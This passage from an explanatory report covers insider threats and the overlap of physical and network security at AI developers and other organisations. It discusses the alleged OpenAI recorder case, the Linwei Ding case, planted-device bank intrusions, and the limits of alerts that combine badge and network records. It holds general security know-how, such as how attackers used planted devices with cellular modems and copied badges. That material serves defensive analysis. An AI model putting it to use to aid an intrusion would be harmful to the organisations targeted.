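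The company has not explained what its models compared. One possible link is the device's MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, prompts sent on September 27 and 28 from the account linked to Alfozan's wife included the MAC address of the device that staff later found. That account and Alfozan's own chatbot account also had identifiers in common. The complaint does not charge his wife.

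If the chatbot was OpenAI's own ChatGPT, the company could have searched its customer records for that address. If it belonged to another company, OpenAI would probably have needed the FBI's help. Either way, some of the most useful evidence may have been in the chatbot's customer records, where neither security team normally looks. Most employers could not search such records themselves. If an AI developer can, its customers may not expect a security team to read their chats while investigating an employee.

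The physical team seems to have supplied the most direct evidence after that. On October 5, security staff opened the unattended bag and found Alfozan's wallet, his ID and a board like the first one, which they removed. He collected the bag from the lost and found the next day and wrote to the company that some items had been stolen. His list included a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses, but no recorder.

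So the two teams combined their evidence fairly quickly, between September 30 and October 9. Any friction between them isn't visible in the response. Detecting the incident took longer than responding to it.

OpenAI also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is somewhat reassuring about the weights, but it reflects only what the company had found by mid-October. It also doesn't cover what people said in the room, which was the alleged target.

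### The defense and the state of the case

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

Prosecutors did argue that he might flee, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News, their memo describes frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there. He allegedly answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He was about to start parental leave and had a one-way ticket for October 12. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", with items such as finding an apartment, though someone planning to move home with a new baby might write the same list.

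On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that the Saudi engineer would not appear in court and ordered him held, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported.

Alfozan's defense disputes the charge and the portrayal of him as a spy. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations "appear wholly out of character" and that the defense would investigate who was responsible. Prosecutors had pointed out that a Saudi military official rebooked the family's flight after the arrest. The defense replied that the official is related to Alfozan's wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story.

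The spy theory has since weakened. In a November motion, the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 24, Judge Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan is to pay half of the bond and three friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

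Tse was deciding only about bail, and the trial is due to start on January 20, 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, was worried that the defense was not receiving all the evidence it should. More may therefore come out about which OpenAI records existed and who looked at them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

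The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, has gone further through the courts. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets about AI while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The local US attorney's version of the announcement says he moved the files from Google's network to his personal account.

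Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The maximum prison term is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count. The indictment includes enough dates to sort the warning signs between the physical and cyber security teams.

| Date | What the indictment describes | Who would have held the signal |
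|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding pastes material from Google files into a notes program on his work laptop, converts the notes to PDFs, and uploads more than 500 files to a personal account | Cyber team |
| November 2023 | He presents his own startup to investors in Beijing | Neither team |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, which Google detects | Cyber team |
| December 4, 6 and 8 | A colleague scans Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in California | Physical team, in the badge log and on camera |
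| December 8 | He tells a Google investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his work | The investigator |
| December 26 | He resigns | Human resources |
| December 29 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads | Cyber team |
| Soon afterward | Google reviews the entrance footage and sees the colleague with the badge | Both teams' evidence now joined |

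Google caught him in two stages. Its monitoring noticed the December upload, but the company accepted his explanation in an interview and his signed statement that he had deleted the files. It searched his past activity only after learning about a public event in Beijing, and found a year of uploads.

The badge log is the most interesting part of the case for a company with two security teams. In the first week of December, it showed Ding in California while he was in China. An investigator who compared it with the location of his connection to Google's network could have noticed the contradiction by December 4. Google could then have asked him about it in the interview four days later, and might have cut off his access more than three weeks before it did.

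But the comparison only works if the investigator has reason to distrust the badge. On its own, the badge log was worse than no log, because it recorded someone as present who wasn't there. The entrance camera showed who was there because it filmed the person using the badge.

Those three weeks came late, because Ding had finished the main series of uploads by May 2023. No known physical record from that year would have exposed them. The weakness was in cyber security. Ding avoided immediate detection partly by copying text into a notes program and saving it as a PDF, and merging the teams would not have changed what the monitoring software checked for.

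### A laptop and a leaked key

Two other cases are less useful for this question because the known signals were all digital. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Nobody disputed that he came to work, so a badge log would add little.

In the other case, contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models. An outside tip exposed them, and neither of Anthropic's security teams had a signal to share with the other.

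### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

The Reuters story about OpenAI describes a problem that leaves even fewer signals. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Several former employees said the recording device had not surprised them.

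Their main complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could read about many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged a thief, but AI agents can now search that much material easily.

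OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". If she meant the recording device, this is only partly right, because OpenAI found the device within about two days but did not stop someone from putting it in an executive conference room.

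The anonymous sources may have grievances, and OpenAI has since changed some of the practices they complain about. But there are five of them, their accounts are specific, and the company conceded in its reply that a large shared repository exists. Access was probably broader than necessary for years. It is harder to judge from outside how much of that unnecessary access remains.

Reuters also reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. In August, before anyone found the recorder, he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. A third executive, from outside both security teams, now has authority over part of the problem. Reuters does not describe how his effort relates to Corporate Security, the physical team.

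### Which cases would a joined view have caught sooner?

| Case | Would combining the teams' records have helped? | What else might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Possibly, by up to two weeks | A lock or camera; searches behind equipment; limits on the internal tool |
| Ding's uploads, 2022 to 2023 | Probably not | Better monitoring of copying to personal accounts |
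| Ding's false badge scans, December 2023 | Yes, by about three weeks | Checking faces as well as cards |
| xAI files (alleged) | No sign that it would | Limits on copying from laptops |
| Anthropic contractors | No | Fixing the flaw that exposed the key |
| Broad code access at OpenAI | No | Narrower access |

The OpenAI recorder case is the hardest to judge. The engineer's last known question to the internal tool was on September 16, and the recorder was placed around September 28. In those 12 days, an analyst with both sets of records could in theory have noticed that an engineer who had asked about executive meetings kept appearing near an executive room.

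In practice, the analyst would have needed a reason to look. Assistants, recruiters and office managers routinely ask about rooms and calendars, and many of them walk past the same doors. A rule broad enough to catch Alfozan in mid-September would probably have flagged many of them too. Walking down a corridor also leaves no badge record, so the rule would have required tracking people by face on camera, which many employees would object to with some justification.

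Simpler controls would have made the search easier, because they produce better signals as well as blocking access. A badge reader on the conference room would record a refused card whenever someone without access tried to enter. If the internal tool declined to describe meetings that the person asking had no right to attend, it would log each refusal. A refused card and several refused questions from the same engineer would justify a phone call. Without such controls, the two teams have little to compare except ordinary behavior.

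The same difficulty is worse when access is broad. Neither team would flag an employee for reading code that the company allows everyone to read. The combined badge and network logs would show that an authorized person came to work and opened authorized files.

These few cases are also a skewed sample, because each became public only after someone noticed something. In several, the first decisive clue was an object behind a television, a presentation in Beijing or a stranger's tip. Insiders who left no such clue would not appear in the table, and combined records might matter most in cases like theirs.

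## How does access to a building become access to a network, and the reverse?

The recorder in OpenAI's conference room was allegedly there to pick up speech. A computer of about the same size can join the office network, giving the person who planted it access from another country. Network access can also give access to a building. Door locks, cameras and cooling systems run on networked computers, so someone who controls the right computer may be able to open a door from far away. A company can also lock out its own staff by accident.

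### From a badge to an account

An intruder who tries to reach the network through the building has to get inside, find something to connect to, and then gain access to an account. The table lists the controls that should stop each step and the team usually responsible for them.

| Step | Control | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|
| Using a copied badge | Encrypted badges | Physical team |
| Borrowing a badge or following someone in | Turnstiles and other anti-tailgating doors; guards who check faces | Physical team |
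| Entering as a visitor | Sign-in and an escort | Physical team, relying on the employee who invited the visitor |
| Plugging a device into a wall socket | Disabled sockets; network admission checks | Cyber team or IT |
| Using an unlocked computer | Automatic screen locks; limits on USB devices | Cyber team, relying on employees |
| Connecting to a server's maintenance port | A locked cabinet; a separate network for maintenance | Physical team for the lock, cyber team for the network |
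| Leaving a device in place | A device inventory; searches of rooms | Cyber team for the inventory, either team for the searches |
| Signing in to an account | Hardware keys; a separate check for each application | Cyber team |

Many older badges send the same number to every reader. Anyone who gets a reader close enough to the card can record the number and copy it to a blank card. An encrypted badge uses a secret key to compute a new response each time, so a recorded response won't open the door later. But replacing badges can take years, and until then, readers that still accept the old cards will also accept copies of them. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from using another person's genuine badge, as Linwei Ding's colleague did at Google.

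Turnstiles don't stop a courier or job candidate whom the receptionist lets through. An escort is supposed to watch these visitors but may leave them alone in a meeting room while fetching coffee.

The meeting room probably has a network socket in the wall or table, wired to a switch, a box that joins the devices on a local network. The cyber team can turn off sockets that nobody uses. It can also set the switch to carry no traffic for a device until the device presents a digital certificate from the company. Many printers, cameras and door controllers can't present a certificate, so companies often admit them by their hardware address, which another device can imitate. Some exceptions to the cyber team's rule therefore exist for the physical team's cameras and door controllers.

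An intruder in a building can use an unlocked computer without signing in, because its user already has. A maintenance port on a server can give the intruder more control. Many servers contain a second, smaller computer that technicians use to restart the main one or reinstall its software, and a person who controls it may not need an ordinary account on the server.

In most other cases, an intruder who connects to the network does not yet have an account. How much the connection helps them depends on whether the company's systems trust a device merely because it is in the office.

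### Planted devices in banks

In 2017 and 2018, criminals used planted devices to steal from at least eight banks in Eastern Europe. The Russian security company Kaspersky investigated the thefts, and its report *DarkVishnya* puts the damage in the tens of millions of dollars. In each case, someone entered a bank building posing as, for example, a courier or a job seeker, and connected a device to the local network, sometimes in a meeting room. Some of the devices were in regional offices, including offices in other countries.

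The criminals used cheap hardware: a netbook or basic laptop, a Raspberry Pi (a computer the size of a credit card), or a Bash Bunny (a USB attack tool that looks like a flash drive). Each device had a built-in or attached cellular modem, so the criminals could reach it without going through the bank's internet connection. They then used the device to look for shared folders and the machines that handled payments, tried to guess or intercept passwords, and installed remote-access software on the computers they got into.

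The banks had trouble finding the source of the attacks. Kaspersky's *DarkVishnya attacks from inside* explains that investigators normally search a list of the company's equipment for the machine where an attack began. That method fails when the attacker brought in a device that isn't on the list. A Bash Bunny could also show up on the network as a flash drive or a keyboard, which few people would think to investigate.

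In a more recent case, such a device lasted at least four months. *UNC2891* (2025), a report by the cybersecurity company Group-IB, describes a Raspberry Pi that an Indonesian bank's security team found connected to a switch behind a cash machine. The device first tried to connect to the bank's systems on February 4, 2024, and was still signing in to one of them on June 6 with a legitimate user's account. The bank called in Group-IB in July.

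According to Group-IB, the bank's own system had assigned the Raspberry Pi three network addresses. A check on which devices may join the network could have refused it when it first connected. Even without that check, an alert for new equipment on the cash machine's switch would have had a good chance of catching it, since very few devices belong there.

The attackers still had access after the Raspberry Pi was removed because they had already installed hidden software on two servers. One was a monitoring server that could reach almost every other server in the data center, and the other was a mail server with its own internet connection. Group-IB found the monitoring server still trying to connect to the unplugged Raspberry Pi. The attackers wanted to reach the server that approves cash withdrawals, but the investigation disrupted the attack before they got there. Group-IB recommends physically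 securing switch ports, along with other measures that all concern software.

Weak building security may not fully explain the intrusion at the Indonesian bank, because the same group had been inside the bank's network before. When Group-IB first investigated, in 2022, it found more than 30 compromised systems and traces going back to November 2017, but it couldn't determine how the attackers had originally entered. They may have needed the Raspberry Pi only because the bank had closed an earlier route.

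Thieves in the United States often open a cash machine, install malicious software and make it dispense money. The inspector general's office of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC OIG) cites an FBI estimate of 700 such cases in 2025, with losses of more than $20 million. Criminals as well as spies therefore routinely use physical access to compromise computers.

An AI developer's model weights would be harder to steal this way than bank passwords. At 20 megabits per second, roughly the upload speed of a good 4G connection, sending one terabyte would take more than four days. But the data would leave over the device's own modem, so a limit on the company's internet connection wouldn't apply, and the limit has to be on the servers that hold the weights.

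### The unauthorized computer at JPL

The best-known case of a small computer on the wrong network, a breach at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, fits this pattern less well than it seems to. In April 2018, JPL discovered that an attacker had been inside its network for about 10 months. *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2019) reports that the attacker got in by targeting an unauthorized Raspberry Pi. The attacker also used an outside partner's account, reached two of JPL's three main networks, and took about 500 megabytes of data in 23 files. Two of the files contained export-controlled information about a Mars mission.

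The inspector general's report doesn't identify who attached the Raspberry Pi. Retellings sometimes suggest that a spy planted it, but an employee who wanted a cheap computer for a project is at least as likely to have attached it. In that case, nobody broke into the building, and the attacker found a machine that the security staff didn't know about.

JPL's rules should have prevented this, because they allowed only registered and approved devices on the internal network. But when auditors checked 13 systems against the laboratory's records, four were not properly recorded. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible for the 13 systems kept their own spreadsheets and copied entries into the official database from time to time. One said that the database's update function sometimes failed and that he later forgot to enter the device. The auditors chose the sample by judgment from a network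 of more than 26,000 computers, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate, but it shows how a device could go unrecorded without bad intent.

The attacker could then move around because JPL had not properly separated its outside partners' systems from one another. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, was worried enough to disconnect from the shared gateway in May 2018. It reconnected in November but was still not using all of the communications data in March 2019.

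### Doors, cameras and cooling as computers

Some attacks on a door system require physical access to its hardware. In a 2025 advisory, CISA warned that one door controller had unprotected USB ports. The board that reads badges and releases the lock connects through those ports, so a person inside the building who could reach the controller, perhaps in an unlocked closet, could attack the door system.

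Attackers can exploit other flaws from a distance. In January 2026, Stockenreitner and Schober, researchers at the consultancy SEC Consult, published more than 20 flaws in door systems made by the Swiss company dormakaba. Large European companies use the systems, including airport operators and energy suppliers. *Hands-Free Lockpicking* reports that an attacker could have opened any door they chose in several ways, and that the manufacturer put the number of affected customers at several thousand. According to the official description of one flaw in the public vulnerability database GCVE, an attacker could also open every connected door permanently and change the administrator's password.

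These were findings by researchers, not reports of break-ins, and SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* says the flaws have been patched. SEC Consult reported the flaws in April 2024, and dormakaba needed two weeks to work out who inside the company was responsible, according to heise online's *Access control systems*. About a year and a half of meetings followed. dormakaba's *Security Advisories* lists the resulting notices under January 26, 2026.

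According to the same GCVE entry, an attacker could have reached the controllers because parts of the customer's network were poorly separated, internal firewalls were missing, and some devices were directly exposed to the internet. The door system's owner would normally patch the controller, and the cyber team would separate it from the rest of the network. Either measure would have made the flaw much less dangerous.

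It is unclear how many companies neglect both, but it is easy to see why some do. Facilities staff buy a door system to last for 10 or 20 years and judge it by whether the doors open. They are reluctant to install updates because one can disrupt entry for a whole building, and the cyber team won't remind them to update door controllers that aren't in its inventory.

Reminders would be frequent. In 2026 alone:

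- CISA's *Anviz Multiple Products* (2026) warned that attackers could gain full control of devices made by Anviz, which sells fingerprint and face readers.
- Another CISA advisory concerned C-CURE 9000, a widely used program for managing doors. The security vendor Trout Software reports that the flaws could let attackers run their own code on its server and that CISA rated them 9.6 out of 10 for severity.
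- Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *CISA ICS security advisories* (2026) lists flaws in building controllers made by Kieback & Peter, published in a single week in May alongside those in several other industrial products.

Trout Software sells protection for such systems, so it has an interest in alarming people, but its description of the door system as "still just a server on your network" is accurate. Building controllers also often manage heating and cooling, and an attacker who could stop a data center's cooling would force its chips to slow down or switch off without touching a server. The cooling system can also provide a way into the network, as in RAND's example of the air-conditioning contractor's account.

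### The Verkada camera breach

Cameras raise the same problem, which is harder to manage when another company runs them over the internet. Verkada, a California firm, sells cameras and door systems that its customers manage through its online service. On March 8 and 9, 2021, attackers found one of its customer support servers exposed to the internet. The server held an administrator's credentials, which gave the attackers access to customers' devices.

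Verkada's *Summary* (2021) says that the attackers viewed video or images from 97 customers and may have accessed up to 4,530 cameras. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, says the hacker "had access to" more than 150,000 live cameras. The FTC's figure counts the cameras the hacker could have opened, while Verkada's is its upper estimate of those the attackers did open. Verkada's figure is more useful for judging the damage, and the FTC's for judging the system's design, because it shows how much depended on one set of credentials. Verkada later agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty over its marketing emails, and the settlement addressed the security failures by requiring a new security program with outside audits.

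For eight customers, the exposed data also included badge credentials. Depending on the type of card, this data might help someone make a working copy and use it to enter the building. Verkada found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its door controllers.

The internet company Cloudflare had Verkada cameras at the entrances and main walkways of five offices. Cloudflare's own account, *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (Graham-Cumming, 2021), explains that the intruder could run commands on the cameras, which were computers inside Cloudflare's office network. The intruder used the cameras to look for an administration page that didn't exist, and Verkada's tools to download old recordings of the San Francisco office.

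The intruder got no further into Cloudflare's systems. The company trusts a device in its offices no more than one outside, and each application requires its own sign-in with a hardware key. Graham-Cumming concedes that the outcome could have been different on a network that trusted everything in the building. The same design would make a planted Raspberry Pi much less useful, and it works even if the guards and the receptionist miss the person carrying it.

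Cloudflare did less well at detecting the intrusion. Its monitoring recorded the cameras' unusual connections, but the published timeline shows no internal alert. A reporter contacted the company 27 hours after the first unauthorized access. More than three hours later, an employee reported a Twitter user's claim to have accessed the cameras, and Cloudflare disconnected all of them within 15 minutes. By then Verkada had cut off the attackers.

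Disconnecting the cameras was an easy decision because the pandemic had kept the offices closed for almost a year. It would be harder in a busy building. The cyber team would want to disconnect compromised cameras at once, but that would leave the physical team without its view of the entrances, possibly when someone planned to walk in.

### Facebook's outage

On October 4, 2021, Facebook locked itself out of its own systems without being attacked. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command disconnected all of the company's data centers from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook's servers then stopped announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet, so its apps became unreachable (Facebook, 2021). The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

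Facebook's engineers normally connected to the network through the network itself to repair it. When that route and its backup both failed, the company had to send people to the data centers. The repair took longer because the buildings are designed to be hard to enter and the equipment inside is designed to be hard to alter. Facebook considered the delay an acceptable tradeoff for better day-to-day security.

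During the outage, some Facebook employees couldn't enter buildings or conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, according to a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Facebook's own explanation doesn't mention badges. Security engineers said they couldn't get to server areas to assess the problem, and an internal memo listed security systems among the tools that had failed. Facebook's global security operations center rated the outage a high risk to people and a moderate risk to assets.

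Facebook attributes the delay at its data centers to strict entry procedures that worked as designed, while the Times describes badge failures that affected some employees. Neither account shows how much of the six-hour outage was due to problems getting into buildings. The evidence is too weak to support the common claim, which combines the two accounts, that broken badges kept engineers away from the servers for hours.

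The badge failures still reveal a dependency on the network that a company could find in advance. Many door controllers keep a local copy of the list of permitted badges and can work for a while without the network. Others have to check each badge against a central server. If they can't reach it, the door may stay locked, which keeps thieves out, or unlock, which lets repair crews in. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a data center or a whole region, but it had never rehearsed the loss of the network connecting its data centers.

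### Which links fall between the teams?

Several of these failures had little to do with the divide between physical and cyber security. Verkada left a server exposed, and Facebook's checking tool had a bug. If a company still uses badges that are easy to copy, its physical team can replace them without the cyber team's permission.

JPL's failures also included confusion within computer security about who should review activity logs, which a merger with the guard force would not have fixed. Staff at the laboratory's cybersecurity operations center regarded system administrators as the first line of defense in reviewing the logs. But nine of the 11 administrators whom the NASA Office of Inspector General interviewed thought they no longer had to review the logs once they had sent them to the center's software, and eight couldn't open that software.

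The live socket in a meeting room is different because the risk depends on decisions by both teams. The physical team decides who may sit in the room and the cyber team decides whether the socket works, but neither decision is obviously wrong to someone who doesn't know about the other. A socket that is harmless in a locked office becomes a risk when the company turns that office into an interview room, and it stays on unless someone tells the cyber team about the change. The published accounts don't show whether the East European banks made this mistake, but a visitor found a working connection in each of them.

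The two teams also have to work together to find the device afterward. The cyber team can notice an unfamiliar address and trace it to a switch, but then someone has to go to the room and look under the table. In a regional office at night, that person is probably a contract guard who has never seen a Bash Bunny. The guard's instructions could include a photograph of one at almost no cost.

Door controllers and cameras are the clearest example of equipment shared by the physical and cyber security teams. The company has to assign someone to patch each device and separate it from the rest of the network. It also has to decide who can take a compromised camera offline when it is still needed.

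A data center also needs a plan for emergency entry when the badge system is down. A mechanical key kept in a safe will open the door, but the guard holding it has to know which engineers to admit, and the staff directory may be down too. A printed list would solve that, provided someone removes the names of people who have left.

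## Can badge records and network logs be combined to catch insiders?

Yes, but the combined records are better for working out what a suspect did than for finding a suspect. A few alerts, such as one for a dismissed employee's badge opening a door, rarely have an innocent explanation. Most others will flag ordinary employees far more often than thieves, because thieves are rare.

### Matching a card to an account

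To compare badge records with network logs, a company needs a list that links each badge to a person and each person to their accounts. Microsoft's *Set up a connector to import physical badging data*, a guide to a commercial insider-risk product, requires the customer to supply each badge record with the employee's account already filled in, along with the door, the time, and whether the door opened.

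The clocks also have to agree. Microsoft asks for times in Coordinated Universal Time, so an evening badge tap in San Francisco carries the next day's date. If a door controller's clock runs ten minutes fast, an employee can appear to sign in before arriving, so the rules need to allow for small timing errors. Microsoft recommends uploading the badge records daily, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop someone from walking out with a drive.

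The company can then apply rules to the matched records.

| Rule | What it might reveal | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in at the office with no entry recorded | An intruder, or someone using a colleague's account | The employee followed a colleague through the door |
| Badge used at the office while the account is active abroad | A borrowed badge or a stolen password | The employee's connection runs through a server in another country |
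| Entry after dismissal | A badge that nobody canceled | A mistake in the personnel records |
| Private office opened while its owner is out of the building | Someone else has the door code | The owner came in behind a colleague |

The second rule could have exposed the badge scans that a colleague made for Linwei Ding at Google. But the rule is becoming less reliable at AI developers because engineers can leave AI agents working under their accounts while they sleep or travel.

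The dismissal rule needs a third source, personnel data. Microsoft's *Identify priority physical assets for Insider Risk Management policies* states that the product cannot connect badge events to departing or dismissed staff unless the customer supplies that data. An alert that a former employee's badge has opened a door is useful even if the visit was harmless, because it shows that nobody cancelled the badge.

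Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang (2018), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection*, tried rules of this kind on staged thefts at the University of Oslo. In one, a man called V entered the building at night behind a colleague who had badged in. V opened another person's office with that person's passcode and took a flash drive. He had hoped to follow the same colleague out, but the colleague had already gone, so V had to use his own card to leave.

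The rules produced three alerts. The first was triggered when V's device joined the Wi-Fi with no record of him entering the building, and the second when he left, again with no record of him entering. The third was triggered when the victim's office was opened while the victim was away. An investigator who saw only the third alert might have started by questioning the victim instead of V.

### What the badge record misses

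What V did is also an ordinary habit. In *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models*, Cheh (2019) searched the card records of a working railway station with restricted equipment rooms. She looked for impossible journeys, where someone had tapped at an inner door without tapping at the door before it, and found 3,999 in 17 months, involving 201 of 781 cardholders. Most of these people were presumably just doing their jobs.

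Offices may be no better. If 5 percent of a company's 5,000 employees followed a colleague through the door on a given day, the rule that flags sign-ins without a badge entry would produce 250 false alerts. Door alarms are a poor substitute for a record of who came in. Cheh watched five doors for a total of eight hours and compared her notes with the records. Only three of the 12 alarms for a door that stayed open too long involved tailgating.

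Badge records often lack exits too. At the station, most doors opened freely from the inside, so the system recorded that a door had opened but not who had left. In such a building, a rule to flag people who entered and never left would flag almost everyone. The Oslo rules could use exits because people there needed a card to get out. Microsoft's record format has no separate field for direction, though a customer could list the entry and exit readers as different doors.

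Remote work makes the absence of a badge record less suspicious. Anthropic tells applicants for its insider-risk investigator job that it expects staff to be in an office at least 25 percent of the time. On many days, then, an employee with no recorded entry is probably at home. A missing entry is useful evidence only if other records, such as which Wi-Fi access point the laptop joined, show that the sign-in came from inside the building.

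Visitors cause a different problem because they usually have no account to match. Microsoft's sample script skips any badge record without a valid email address, although it lists the addresses it rejected. Cheh compared card records with the paper sign-in book for a server room and found that in 36 of 80 visits, the book listed visitors who didn't appear in the card records. The book was also unreliable, because about 60 percent of the entries in the card records had no matching visit in the book.

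Shared accounts cause similar trouble on the network side. If six researchers use one account on a laboratory computer, the company can't match the account's activity to any one of them. The company can stop allowing shared accounts on sensitive machines, which would be worth doing even if it never compared badge records with network logs.

### Nine true alerts and 5,500 false ones

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 1.1 million person-days, and an insider does something malicious on 10 of those days. A rule that flags 90 percent of malicious days and 0.5 percent of innocent ones will produce 9 true alerts and about 5,500 false ones, so only about one alert in 600 will be real.

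The false alerts come to 25 per workday, and at 15 minutes each, one analyst could check them all. But a real case would appear about once every five weeks, after hundreds of harmless alerts, so the analyst could easily dismiss it as another false one.

Now suppose the company acts on an alert only when a second, independent signal also appears. The second signal appears on 80 percent of malicious days and 1 percent of innocent ones. About 7 of the 9 true alerts remain, and the 5,500 false ones fall to 55, or about one every four workdays. About one in nine of the remaining alerts is real.

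The benefit of combining the two rules depends largely on their being independent, meaning that an innocent employee who triggers the first is no more likely than anyone else to trigger the second. In practice, the same harmless event often triggers both. Security Management's *The Benefit of Converging Physical Security Data with Insider Threat Programs*, by an executive at a company that sells weapons detectors, gives the example of an employee who starts badging in after hours three weeks after being denied a promotion, while their downloads increase. That pattern is worth checking, but an engineer with a deadline also stays late and downloads more.

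The table changes only how often the second signal appears among innocent people the first rule has already flagged.

| Chance of the second signal after a false first alert | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 55 | 1 in 9 |
| 5 percent | 275 | 1 in 39 |
| 20 percent | 1,100 | 1 in 154 |
| 50 percent | 2,750 | 1 in 383 |

Correlation has much less effect on the true alerts. With these catch rates, both signals must appear on either 7 or 8 of the 10 malicious days, however correlated they are. So when a company chooses a second signal, it should worry less about how many thieves the signal catches than about whether its innocent cause differs from the first signal's. Late entry and late downloads are a poor pair, since working late explains both. A transfer to a personal storage account would be a better match for late entry.

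The calculation treats each day separately, which slightly understates how useful the rules are. If one insider was responsible for all 10 malicious days, the company would need to detect only one of those days. False alerts would also cluster on the same people, such as night-shift technicians, and an analyst could learn to recognize them. But a patient insider might learn the same patterns and act during a night shift.

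Requiring two signals also misses some insiders. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated a company with three risky employees, one of whom carelessly published passwords and did nothing else suspicious. A rule that required two signals would never flag him. Flynt therefore ran a separate check for events that are serious enough on their own. Entering the building after being dismissed is another such event.

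### How well has this worked in tests?

The 0.5 percent false-alarm rate in the example may be optimistic. The published tests vary too much to rank, and several omit the figure a security team would most want.

| Test | Data | Method | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheh, simple list | Real card taps at a railway station, with simulated intruders | Flag any space new to that card | 65% of intruder taps | 3% of ordinary taps |
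| Cheh, room sequence | Same | Flag unusual moves between rooms | 72% | 9% |
| Cheh, full route | Same | Flag unusual routes as well as rooms | 80% | 13% |
| Mavroeidis and colleagues | Ten staged incidents at a university | Analysts search joined door and network records | Every insider | Not reported |
| Flynt | Synthetic chats, emails, sign-ins and computer events | Ten AI models read the records | Both insiders in the main scoring, by all ten models | 1 of 48 innocent employees for most models; 39 of 48 for the worst |

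Cheh's test is the most informative for buildings because it used real records of 141,357 badge taps by 590 people over about 14 months. The intruders were simulated. For each one, a program picked a room and added the taps someone would make on the shortest route there. *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, 2019) is a peer-reviewed version of the work.

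The two more elaborate methods flagged 9,187 and 12,929 of about 98,000 ordinary taps. Cheh points out that this would cut a reviewer's work by more than 85 percent compared with checking every tap, which hardly anyone does. At a company with 27,000 taps per weekday, a 9 percent rate would mean about 2,400 false alerts a day.

Part of that rate comes from the experiment itself, because after each simulated intrusion the cardholder's next genuine tap also looked out of place, and the program counted it as a false alarm. A building with few intruders would have fewer of these errors. The simple list is less attractive than it looks because it missed every intruder who kept to rooms the cardholder had visited before, as most real insiders could.

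Longer journeys were easier to spot. On four-tap routes, the full-route method flagged the first tap 68 percent of the time and the fourth tap 98 percent of the time. It also worked better for people with regular habits, such as station operators, than for repair crews, who go wherever something has broken.

Cheh reduced false alarms about repair crews by adding records of equipment failures, so that a visit to a room with a broken pump no longer looked strange. For four rooms where the failure records were clear enough, this cut the false-alarm rate for some users by an average of 45 percentage points. An AI developer could likewise use travel bookings, repair tickets and on-call schedules to clear innocent people. Checking these records would be less intrusive than reading more of an employee's messages.

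The Oslo exercise was a fair test of an investigation, but its perfect score doesn't show whether the rules would have picked out a thief from a year of ordinary traffic. Each incident went to a master's student who had an hour's training on the system. In the incident described in full, the student already knew which office the thief had entered and roughly when.

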